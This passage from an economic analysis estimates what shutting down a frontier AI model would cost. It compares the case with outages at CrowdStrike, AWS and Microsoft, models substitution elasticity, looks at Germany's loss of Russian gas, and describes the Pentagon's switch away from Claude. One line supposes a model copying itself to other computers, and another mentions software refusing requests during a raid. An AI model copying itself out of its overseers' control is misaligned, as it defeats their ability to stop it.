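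The figure could also be too high. In a month a firm can move its work to another model, hire people, or drop tasks that weren't worth doing. Some adaptation is quick, as the Italians' rush to get around the ban shows, though that workaround would fail if the provider stopped the model for everyone. Nobody has yet observed a loss long enough for a firm to retrain its staff, or one that removed every frontier model at once.

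The evidence shows that people can keep working when a chatbot suddenly disappears. Programmers kept programming, markets stayed open, and the measured losses were mostly a few percent, though the number of new programs fell by a third on the worst days. The evidence about a lasting shutdown is much weaker. The longest loss of access that anyone has studied lasted four weeks, in Italy, when even ChatGPT's first users had had it for only four months and so had little time to forget how to work without it.

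## What the CrowdStrike and AWS outages cost

Failures of ordinary software have so far done much more damage than failures of AI, and insurers have tried to estimate the cost. The two most closely studied are a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 and a breakdown at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, in October 2025. The estimates are some of the best dollar figures for the sudden loss of something that thousands of companies rely on, though it is less clear how well they apply to AI.

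### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike sells a program that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. It runs deep inside the operating system so that an intruder can't easily turn it off, but this also means that a mistake in it can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update with such a mistake, a mismatch between 21 input fields and 20, according to Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance mathematicians. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart.

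Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. But these included computers at airport check-in desks and in hospitals, because large organizations are the main buyers of this kind of security software.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but this did not fix computers that had already installed it. Technicians had to go to many of them and delete a file by hand. TechTarget reported that airlines, health care organizations and government agencies were still dealing with the effects the following week.

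The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*, a report by Parametrix, which insures businesses against outages. The report found disruption at 124 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and put their direct losses at $5.4 billion, or about $44 million each. It excluded Microsoft because of Microsoft's part in the event. CrowdStrike has said it works with 298 of the Fortune 500, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, so well over half of those customers escaped serious trouble. Most software companies did too, because they run their servers on Linux instead of Windows.

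Health care companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion and airlines at $0.86 billion, Claims Journal reported. Relative to their size, airlines lost by far the most. The six airlines counted take in about $513 million a day together, so they lost about 1.7 days' revenue, while health care companies lost about a quarter of a day's. A hospital can postpone a hip operation by a week and still be paid for it, but an airline can't sell seats on a flight after its departure date has passed. The health care figure also excludes any harm the delays caused patients.

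Manufacturers, the largest group by revenue, lost only $36 million.

Delta Air Lines, which took about five days to recover, estimated its loss at roughly $500 million. That makes Parametrix's total of $860 million for six airlines look plausible, but its average of $143 million per airline looks unrepresentative. If Delta lost $500 million of that total, the other five lost about $72 million each on average.

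Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or between $540 million and $1.08 billion. Large companies agree to bear much of any loss themselves, and they often buy less cover than an outage could cost them. Three days after the crash, the rating agency Fitch reported market estimates of worldwide insured losses of about $5 billion to nearly $10 billion. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put them below $1 billion. Early estimates can therefore differ by a factor of five or more even for insured losses, the part of the loss that insurers understand best.

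### The AWS outage

On the night of October 19, 2025, programs in AWS's northern Virginia data centers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Computers look up each other's addresses in a directory, and the database's entry had gone blank. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of a program were updating the directory at the same time. One was running late and wrote an old entry over a new one. The other then deleted old entries, including the one the late copy had just written. The automatic system couldn't repair the damage, so engineers fixed it by hand.

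The AWS disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours and was much worse at the start. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) reports that the region's core services were largely unavailable for 2 hours and 36 minutes. For another 7.5 hours, customers had difficulty starting new servers, although servers already running stayed up.

Companies rent more servers when they are busy. A taxi app might use 100 servers overnight and 400 during the morning rush. If it can't start the extra 300, it slows down or fails just as its customers arrive. A company that uses the same number of servers all day might hardly notice. Parametrix found that transport, trading and logistics companies suffered most from this part of the outage because their demand rises in the morning.

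The time of day kept the cost down. In New York, the worst part ran from 2:48 to about 5:24 in the morning, when most American businesses had few customers. Parametrix estimated the total loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. That estimate leaves out British and other foreign companies, and in London the worst part began at 7:48 on a Monday morning and lasted well into working hours.

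Some customers could not fall back on the phone either, because the outage disrupted the call-center software that AWS rents to companies. People who called those companies heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

During the AWS outage, about 30% of the more than 7,000 online service providers that Parametrix monitors had some disruption, the most it had recorded. CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) cites Reuters, which called the outage the biggest internet disruption since CrowdStrike. Yet Parametrix's cost estimate for AWS is only about a tenth of its estimate for CrowdStrike, and the true gap is probably wider, because the CrowdStrike figure covers only the Fortune 500 while the AWS figure covers all US companies. The number of companies affected is a poor guide to the cost. AWS engineers could repair the directory for everyone at once, whereas after the CrowdStrike crash somebody had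 to visit a computer at each airport gate.

CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated that the AWS outage affected nearly 70,000 organizations and that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million. It expected the total to be near the low end because the outage was short, AWS would probably reimburse customers, and some companies wouldn't think a claim worth the effort. Many policies also start paying only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* notes that this may limit cover even when a policy has few other restrictions.

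A rough calculation supports the low end of CyberCube's range. If insurers covered the same 10% to 20% of losses from the AWS outage that Parametrix expected them to cover after CrowdStrike, they would pay between $50 million and $130 million. At the top of CyberCube's range, they would pay almost as much as Parametrix estimates US companies lost in total.

### How an outage becomes a dollar figure

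To estimate a loss of this kind, a modeler needs to know which companies the outage hit, how much money each makes through the failed system in an hour, how long the system was down, and how much of the lost business came back later. For one company, the basic calculation is:

lost revenue = revenue per hour × share that depends on the system × hours lost × share of sales never recovered

Suppose an online shop sells $1 million of goods an hour, and 60% of its sales go through servers that fail for five hours. The shop misses $3 million of orders during the outage. If customers place 70% of those orders the next day, the shop loses $0.9 million of revenue. A modeler who assumes that nobody comes back would estimate the loss at $3 million. A careful modeler also adds costs such as overtime and refunds, subtracts what the shop saved by not buying and shipping the goods, and repeats the calculation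 for thousands of other companies.

Modelers can measure the length of an outage quite well. Parametrix runs 18.5 billion tests a year to see whether cloud services are working. Modelers can't observe as directly whether a customer who gave up on Monday bought the same thing on Tuesday, so estimates of lost sales depend more on past cases and judgment. Parametrix's CrowdStrike report gives the affected companies' revenue and the estimated loss, but not the formula that connects them.

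The companies that made these estimates also have a commercial interest in them. Parametrix sells policies that pay an agreed sum automatically when an outage passes a certain length, and it published its AWS figure alongside a pitch for them. Large losses that ordinary insurance won't cover help it sell these policies. CyberCube's customers are insurers, and it praised the industry's "levelheadedness" in its statement on AWS. Both companies' figures may still be right, and both would lose credibility if their estimates were far off.

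A larger problem is that the figures are incomplete. The $5.4 billion for CrowdStrike excludes smaller companies, foreign companies and households, so it doesn't count the losses of stranded airline passengers. Parametrix also says it didn't count losses that spread from one company to another, and that the total damage was therefore probably higher.

Other omissions make the figures too high as a measure of what the country lost. If a stranded Delta passenger buys a ticket from United, Delta's loss is partly United's gain, but an estimate that adds up the affected companies' losses may count only Delta's loss. Businesses can also catch up on delayed work. An office that can't send invoices on Monday can send twice as many on Tuesday, and if the customers still pay, it loses some overtime pay and a day's interest.

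During the AWS outage, some commentators put its cost in the billions. Counting everyone's lost working time can easily produce such a figure. If 20 million people each lost an hour of work worth $50, the total would be $1 billion. But that assumes they did nothing useful for the whole hour and never made up the work. Parametrix's figure covers financial losses to US companies, so the two estimates can differ widely even if the arithmetic in both is correct.

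### Cloudflare and the outages of November 2026

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. On November 18, 2025, it began returning error messages for many sites, including ChatGPT and the social network X. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after nearly six.

Cloudflare said that a database change had doubled the size of a file used by its bot filter, which made the file larger than the software allowed and caused the software to crash. The filter uses machine learning to classify visitors as people or programs, so a large part of the web depended on an older kind of AI. The crash did not result from an error in the model's classifications. Engineers fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the file.

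The cost of such an outage is hard to add up because most of it falls on the websites' owners. A shop that loses orders for three hours may not know how many visitors saw the error message, or how many of them would have bought something.

A year later, several large systems failed within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), among others. The FAA stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.

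The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not responsible. The FAA's early investigation pointed to two sites, including one in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

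The NSA's case is indirectly connected to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after security repairs. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organizations were hurrying to install the fixes. Senator Mark Warner thought efforts to make systems safer had probably caused the disruptions in general, but the explanations from Microsoft and the FAA so far offer little support for this.

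The week also looks less alarming when compared with earlier years. Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, logged 6.4 million US reports in seven days, four times the usual number. But *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the head of research at Downdetector's parent company, who called the timing "a bit of a coincidence". His data for the United States and Britain show outages declining since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. Downdetector's reports don't show what caused an outage, so some of the outages may still have shared a cause.

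The Microsoft outage severely disrupted email and other office services for about 18 hours and lasted about 38 hours in all, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). That is well beyond the usual insurance waiting periods, yet CyberCube expected insurers to pay less than $100 million. It reasoned that email isn't in the "critical transaction path" of most businesses and that people easily found other ways to communicate. The insurance broker Acrisure estimated $700 million, and Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reported a range of up to $1 billion.

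If insurers covered 10% to 20% of the total loss, payouts of $100 million to $1 billion would imply a total of $500 million to $10 billion. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the percentages come from very large companies after a different kind of failure.

The FAA's stop was much shorter, but the investment firm Bernstein estimated that it cost the four largest US airlines at least $345 million (Vasile, 2026, *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*). Four hours without flights, and the days of cancellations and delays that followed, may therefore have cost four companies as much as a day without email cost many thousands. The airlines had no other way to get planes into the air, while people without email could still send messages by other means.

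### A cloud provider offline for days

None of these outages took a whole cloud provider offline for days. In 2018, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the risk modeler AIR Worldwide estimated what that would cost the United States. According to Verisk, which owns AIR, the cost would be $15 billion if a top provider were down for three to six days, with insurers paying up to $3 billion. The model covered 12.4 million organizations, and the 95% confidence interval around its central figure was $11 billion to $19 billion.

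That interval is probably too narrow, because it reflects the uncertainty within the model but not what the modelers might have misunderstood about how companies use the cloud. A year earlier, Lloyd's had put the worldwide cost of an extreme cloud failure at between $15 billion and $121 billion, according to Actuarial Review. Companies have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then, which would raise the cost, although some have learned to spread that work over several regions or providers. A later Lloyd's estimate, of $3.5 trillion, is for a malicious attack meant to do as much damage as possible.

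As a crude comparison, if losses continued at the average rate of the fourteen-and-a-half-hour AWS outage, three days would cost about $3 billion and six days about $6 billion. Losing the whole provider would cost more, because the outage was centered on one region, was severe for less than three hours, and began at night. A figure of $15 billion is therefore believable, but no outage so far confirms it.

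In the Lloyd's model, companies outside the thousand largest bear 63% of the loss. If the same were true of the CrowdStrike outage, the US total would have been close to $15 billion instead of $5.4 billion. The real total was probably below $15 billion, since CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organizations.

The two estimates differ on which industries suffer. Manufacturers bear up to $8.5 billion of the loss in the Lloyd's model, more than half the total, whereas they lost almost nothing in the CrowdStrike crash. This may only be because losing the cloud is different from losing office computers, but it's still a good reason not to use one outage to predict the next.

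### Compared with a day's output

The United States has recently produced about $30 trillion of goods and services a year, or roughly $82 billion a day. The table compares each loss with one day's output, using the 2018 figure of about $55 billion for the Lloyd's estimate.

| Event | Whose losses | Estimated loss | Share of one day's US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | 6.6% |
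| AWS, 2025 | US companies | $500–650 million | 0.6–0.8% |
| FAA ground stop, 2026 | The four largest US airlines | At least $345 million | At least 0.4% |
| Top cloud provider offline for 3–6 days (modeled) | 12.4 million US organizations | $15 billion | 27% |

The loss from the modeled failure, spread over the several days it lasts, is between 5% and 9% of daily output. Even the CrowdStrike figure is only about 0.07% of the country's quarterly output, too little to stand out in the national accounts.

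These percentages give a sense of scale, but they don't mean that output fell by 6.6% on the day of the CrowdStrike crash. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, counts the value each company adds to what it buys from others. If an airline loses a $300 fare but saves $60 of fuel, its revenue falls by $300, while GDP may fall by only about $240. If the passenger spends the $300 on a hotel instead, GDP may hardly change. Overtime for the technicians who repaired the computers is a cost to the airline, but if the airline hires an outside firm for the repairs, that firm's revenue rises.

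## Why outage losses misstate the cost of shutting down an AI model

The easiest way to estimate the cost of a shutdown is to scale up the loss from an outage, but the result is almost certainly wrong and could be too high or too low. At the rate US companies lost money during the AWS outage, a nineteen-day shutdown, as long as Fable 5's, would cost between $16 billion and $20 billion.

### Why the figures can be too high

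A cloud outage stops far more than AI. In the AWS outage, customers mostly lost ordinary computing, so the resulting loss is closer to the cost of cutting power to a data center than to the cost of stopping one model.

An outage can also disable the fallback, as the AWS outage did for companies that rented their call-center software from AWS. If only the model behind the hypothetical bank's assistant stops, the bank's phones and customer records still work, so clerks can take calls while engineers connect the assistant to something else.

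Outages come without notice, but a month's warning of a shutdown would lower the cost to the bank by letting it hire temporary staff and test a rival's model. Such warning is possible mainly when the danger is slow to develop. A shutdown can be as sudden as Fable 5's was, especially if a government thinks a model is copying itself to other computers.

Some of the work lost in an outage is only delayed. Suppose a bank's loan office does $100,000 worth of work a day and loses one day to an outage, but its staff clear 90% of the backlog by working late the following week. An estimate based on idle hours would put the loss at $100,000, but the bank loses only $10,000 worth of work plus the cost of the overtime.

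### Why they can be too low

The same loan office shows why the loss from a long shutdown can't be found by multiplying the loss from a short one. At $10,000 a day, sixty working days would come to $600,000. But if the office had no other way to work, it would lose nearly $6 million, because the staff couldn't clear sixty days of loans by working late and the customers would have borrowed elsewhere by then.

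Firms also get through short interruptions on their savings and inventory. For example, a small online shop might rely on AI to answer customers and have enough cash for six weeks. Without the AI, it would lose a third of its sales, and for six weeks that would be its only loss. In the seventh week it would be unable to pay its rent and would close, losing the rest of its sales, and it may not reopen when the model comes back.

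Faded skills also matter more in a long shutdown. A doctor who is out of practice at reading scans without AI can put off the hard ones for an afternoon, but not for three months.

When a single AI service fails, its users can switch to a rival's, so the measured loss is small. They couldn't do that if every provider had to stop its frontier models at the same time. The dollar figures for outages also leave out many people a shutdown would affect, such as households and users abroad.

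Scaling up losses from the AWS outage probably gives much too high a figure for stopping one model for a few days while its rivals keep running. The same method puts the cost of stopping all frontier models for a year at $300 billion to $390 billion, or a little over 1% of US output, which could easily be too low.

### How much output depends on one input

Economists have a standard way to think about losing something that production needs. Divide everything an economy uses into two inputs: AI, and everything else, such as workers, buildings and ordinary software. Let s be AI's share of total cost and x the fraction of the AI that is still running. The amount of everything else stays the same. If output was 1 before the loss, it is now

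Y = [s × x^r + (1 − s)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily firms can replace AI with other inputs. If AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other inputs, firms use σ% less of it relative to them. The formula assumes that σ is the same however much AI is left.

Suppose AI accounts for 1% of costs (s = 0.01), a figure chosen only for illustration, and its supply falls by half (x = 0.5).

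If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and 0.5 to the power −1 is 2. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 = 1.01. Raising that to the power −1 gives 0.990, so output falls by 1%.

If σ is 0.1, then r is −9, and 0.5 to the power −9 is 512. The bracket comes to 5.12 + 0.99 = 6.11. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.818, so output falls by 18%.

If σ is 1, r is zero and the formula divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches x^s. Here that is 0.5^0.01, or 0.993, a fall of 0.7%.

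Doubling AI's share of costs to 2% raises the loss much less than lowering σ does. With σ at 0.5 the loss rises from 1% to 2%, and with σ at 0.1 it rises from 18% to 24%. σ matters more because it determines how much of everything else is useless without AI, whereas the share measures only what people pay for AI. When σ is zero, half the workers and machines have nothing to do and output falls by 50%, whether AI was 1% of costs or 10%.

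The economist Larry Summers once mocked the habit of judging an input's importance only by its share of the economy. Electricity is about 4% of the economy, so by that logic losing 80% of it would reduce output by about 3%, when in fact little of the economy would be left. Geerolf (2022) repeats the story in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* as a warning against small estimates of such losses.

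But the formula can also give absurdly large losses. If x is zero, output is zero for any σ of 1 or less, even if AI was a thousandth of costs. Geerolf points out that if the formula treated one town's natural gas as a separate input, a complete shortage there would reduce the whole country's GDP to zero. An economy that lost its frontier models would still produce output, since it managed without them a few years ago. The formula goes wrong because, with σ at 1 or below, it assumes that production needs at least some AI and that nothing else can take its place.

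The simplest fix is to count the fallback as AI that is still running. If every frontier model stops, but older models, simpler software and extra staff can do half of the frontier models' work, then x is 0.5 instead of zero. The table shows the fall in output for different fallbacks, again with AI at 1% of costs.

| Share of AI's work the fallback can do | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
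| 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1% | 18% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 4% | 67% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Where AI is hard to replace, a fallback that can do four fifths of AI's work instead of half cuts the loss from 18% to 0.7%. A small error in estimating the fallback can therefore cause a large error in the estimated loss. An estimate could also count the same replacement twice, because a clerk who takes over from the assistant could appear either as a fallback or as a higher σ.

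### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 German economists and industrialists had a bitter public argument that depended largely on the value of σ. Germany had been buying about 55% of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing gas by ship. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce GDP by 0.5% to 3%, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the first year of the pandemic.

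The top of that range came from the formula above. With gas at 1% of costs, σ at 0.1 and a 30% cut in supply, output falls by 2.3%. The forecasters rounded this up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out.

Business leaders expected something far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" The head of an industry-funded research institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to more than 12%. Many people feared a cascade, in which a gas shortage would stop the glassworks, a lack of glass would stop the bottling of medicines, and so on through the economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work", and Germany kept buying the gas.

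Russia then cut the supply itself, in stages from June 2022 and completely at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) examines what happened. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were partly judging their own work, though most of their figures come from official statistics.

From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas supplies equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries made up 33 percentage points of that. Germans also used 20% less gas than before, which left some to store. GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated.

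The cascade didn't happen. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by almost 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and imported some from its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. Within a month of Brudermüller's warning, the company had told investors that it could halve its gas use without stopping production.

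Brudermüller may have believed both statements, because substitution is easier for a whole economy than for one machine. A furnace built for gas can't burn oil tomorrow, so its σ is zero. But its owner can buy glass from abroad, and the owner's customers can switch to plastic. Similarly, if a bank lost its AI assistant and couldn't replace it, some of its customers would move to a bank that still had one, so the economy would lose less than the bank did.

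But companies that had bet on cheap Russian gas also had a reason to exaggerate. Moll and colleagues complain that the government asked the biggest gas users what a cutoff would cost and gave more weight to their answers than to economists. A government thinking of shutting down a model would face the same problem, because the model's heaviest users would know the most about the cost and have the most to gain by overstating it.

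### What helped Germany

Economists expect σ to rise as people get more time to adjust, and time did help in Germany, where at least one glassmaker converted its furnaces from gas to oil. This is a good reason not to estimate σ from an outage, since a business that can do nothing about losing a model within a few hours may be able to do a great deal within several months.

Germany also had several months to fill its gas stores before winter. Moll and colleagues calculate that if the supply had stopped on April 1, the stores would still have been a quarter full when the winter ended, instead of about 65% full. By their calculation, Germany wouldn't have run out of gas, but an earlier cutoff could still have cost more. They concede that prices would probably have risen sooner or further.

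Imports helped more than anything else. Norway supplied about half of the extra gas, and much of the rest came by ship, mostly through ports in neighboring countries. Germany also passed on less gas to its neighbors. In a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton says the most important reason the damage was limited was that trade let Germany share the adjustment with other countries.

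The government offset part of the price increase with subsidies that still encouraged people to save energy. For a household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 5 cents each, a price of 25 cents would have raised the bill from €500 to €2,500. The state paid it about €1,040, based on its past use. The payment stayed the same if the household turned down the heating, so each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut its bill by the full 25 cents.

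Moll and colleagues estimate that mild weather, which many people credited, accounted for less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022. Germany also had bad luck, because repairs to French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower forced Europe to burn more gas for electricity.

### What the critics answered

Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, objects that a small fall in GDP doesn't mean a small loss, because Germany had been expecting strong growth. Measured against forecasts made before Russia invaded Ukraine, the one-year loss was 4.3% of output and 3.4% of real wages. The same method gives an output loss of 2.5% for the pandemic and 5.8% for the 2008 financial crisis.

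Krebs is right that the right comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. But the 4.3% includes everything the war did to Germany, such as the uncertainty and the central bank's response, so the loss of gas alone probably cost less. Krebs had also written one of the most pessimistic forecasts, a 12% loss, for the trade union federation. He now argues that government decisions and luck averted the worst case, a physical shortage of gas. Moll and colleagues reply that, given how little GDP changed, a 12% loss would mean Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12%.

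Geerolf, who wrote before the outcome was clear, objected instead that nobody knew σ well enough to rule out a disaster. With a 30% cut in gas, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.04 raises the loss from 2.3% to 15.3%. Published estimates of σ for gas averaged 0.18, but a quarter were 0.05 or lower, which would mean a loss of at least 11.3%.

He also doubted that σ stays constant. A chemical plant can heat its tanks without gas, but it can't replace gas that is an ingredient of its product. The first cuts would therefore be easy to absorb, and later ones much harder. The same may well be true of AI. A company that lost a tenth of its AI would stop using it to summarize meetings, but if it lost nine tenths, it might be unable to repair its own software.

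Even with a constant σ, output losses grow faster than the cut in gas. If σ is 0.05, losing 20% of the gas reduces output by 2.7%, and losing 30% reduces it by 11.3%. Germany managed with 20% less gas mainly because other countries sold it the rest.

Hamilton largely agrees with the original forecast but points out that its formula assumes every worker and machine stays busy, which rules out a recession. In a real crisis, people who pay more for energy buy fewer cars, and carmakers lay off workers. Moll and colleagues accept that omitting this kind of fall in spending was probably the forecast's biggest gap. In the discussion of their paper, Benjamin Harris asked why a shortage of computer chips had hurt manufacturers so much more than the loss of Russian gas. Chips are also a small share of the cost of a car, but a carmaker can't finish the car without them.

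The forecasters were much closer than the people who wrongly predicted collapse, even if the true cost was somewhat above the forecasters' range. The episode is good evidence that a rich economy can cope with losing its largest supplier of something important when other suppliers remain. Shutting down one AI provider would be a similar case. The episode is much weaker evidence about stopping all frontier models at once, because no other country or company could then sell an equally good replacement.

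### What an estimate would need

An estimate for a shutdown should compare the economy with and without it over the same period, as Krebs did for the gas crisis. It should also give a range, since small changes in σ or the fallback can change the answer tenfold. Beyond that, it would have to specify:

- Scope: which models stop, in which countries, and who is exempt. The estimate should leave out ordinary software that keeps running, and include the small firms, households and foreign users that outage figures usually miss.
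- Notice: whether users have an hour, a week or six months to prepare, and whether they can use the time. A hospital that gets a month's warning but can't sign a contract with a new supplier in under three has little use for the month.
- Duration: separate figures for a day, a month and a year, because backlogs, savings and σ all change over time. It also matters whether people know how long the stop will last. A firm that expects the model back next week won't retrain its staff, even if the shutdown goes on to last a year.
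- Fallback: how much of the work another model, older software or people can do, measured by having them do it. The test should assume that everyone else needs the same fallback on the same day.
- Time to recover: how long the losses continue after the model comes back. Delta was still recovering from the CrowdStrike crash days after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update. After a long shutdown some firms would have closed, and others would have changed their way of working and might not want to change back.

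## Switching to another model or an older one

The argument's third premise is that no substitute will be ready in time. Whether that is true depends heavily on who is switching and from what. A programmer can change chatbots in about an hour, but the US Defense Department took more than six months in 2026 to replace one company's model, even though several rivals were eager to take over the work.

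### What a switch involves

Suppose the provider of the model behind the hypothetical bank's assistant has to withdraw it. If the bank already has an account with a rival provider, its engineers can redirect customers' messages in minutes by changing the address the software sends them to. This step is easy even on the US military's classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the software company Palantir says, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones."

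Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an automatic switch to Opus 4.8 for blocked requests. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation, according to the company's explanation in Constellation Research. At first, people who used Fable 5 to develop their own AI got a weaker model without notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make those switches visible after researchers complained. Switches like these are the easiest kind, because one company makes both models and controls the software around them.

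A bank that switches to a rival's model also has to adapt what it built around the old one. Its prompts, the written instructions that tell the assistant how to behave, may run to several pages, and employees will have adjusted them by trial and error to suit the old model. When the Pentagon tested several companies' models in the spring of 2026, the models responded differently to the same prompts, and testers got better results by changing the prompts for each model, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The assistant may also use tools, such as a program that looks up a balance, and the new model may call them in the wrong format or at the wrong time.

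Agents are more sensitive than chatbots to a change of model because they work through many steps in a row. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it finishes about 98% of its tasks without an error. With a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 82%. Someone asking a chatbot single questions might never notice the difference.

These connections can matter more than the choice of model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's AI portal, GenAI.mil, which had no API access, didn't let users build agents and couldn't access the official's inbox. By then the portal offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in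 Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so the official had good models to use. The twelvefold difference is one person's guess, but it suggests that a new model may be of little use until someone connects it to other systems.

The bank then has to test the new model, for example by giving it old customer messages and checking its answers. Ruling out rare mistakes takes a lot of testing. If the model answers 3,000 messages without a serious error, the bank can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. At two minutes an answer, checking them takes 100 hours, or two and a half days for five employees. In an emergency the bank could switch first and test later, accepting some wrong answers about mortgages, but a hospital would have more reason to test before switching.

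Some organizations also need official approval for the new system. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March 2026 that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Officials can shorten these procedures because they wrote them, but a rushed switch makes the kind of mistake the procedures are meant to catch more likely.

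Finally, staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. For example, a clerk who knows the old assistant often got exchange rates wrong may check every rate and miss a fee that the new assistant made up.

### What people can fall back on

The best fallback depends on how much has stopped.

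| Fallback | One model stops | All of one provider's models stop | All frontier models stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's frontier model | Available | Available, if the rival has room | Gone |
| An earlier version from the same provider | Available | Gone | Available, if it is weak enough to be exempt |
| An open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Available | Available | Available, if it is weak enough to be exempt |
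| Simpler software | Available | Available | Available |
| Manual work | Available, if enough people know how | The same | The same |

Switching to an earlier version from the same provider usually requires the fewest changes, because the contract, the message format and many prompts stay the same. This was the obvious choice for customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

No provider can withdraw an open-weight model, but the bank would need its own or rented chips and people to keep the model running, and it would probably have to accept weaker answers. Simpler software, such as a phone menu, handles only the requests that somebody foresaw. Manual work can handle almost anything but is slow.

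The bank can also use a smaller model alongside human clerks. If a small open-weight model can answer 70% of customers' messages, the bank needs clerks for only the other 30%, though those will include most of the difficult ones.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest known switch away from a frontier model began as a contract dispute. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model allowed on the military's classified networks. One of its main uses was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps choose targets. Claude was sifting and summarizing intelligence reports during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A retired admiral told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand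 potential targets a day. Kahn says that Claude was not connected to the weapons themselves.

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Before the talks failed, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that a senior official had admitted Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

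Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, found this dependence alarming. Michael says Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, though Anthropic told Axios that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Michael began to wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on the leadership's shock at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative."

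Most versions of the argument treat dependence as a reason to leave a system running, but here it also gave officials a reason to get rid of one, because they didn't want a single company to be able to stop them.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to phase it out and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that barred contractors from using Claude on military work. On March 6 the Defense Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove the company's technology within 180 days, even from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities that had "no viable alternative".

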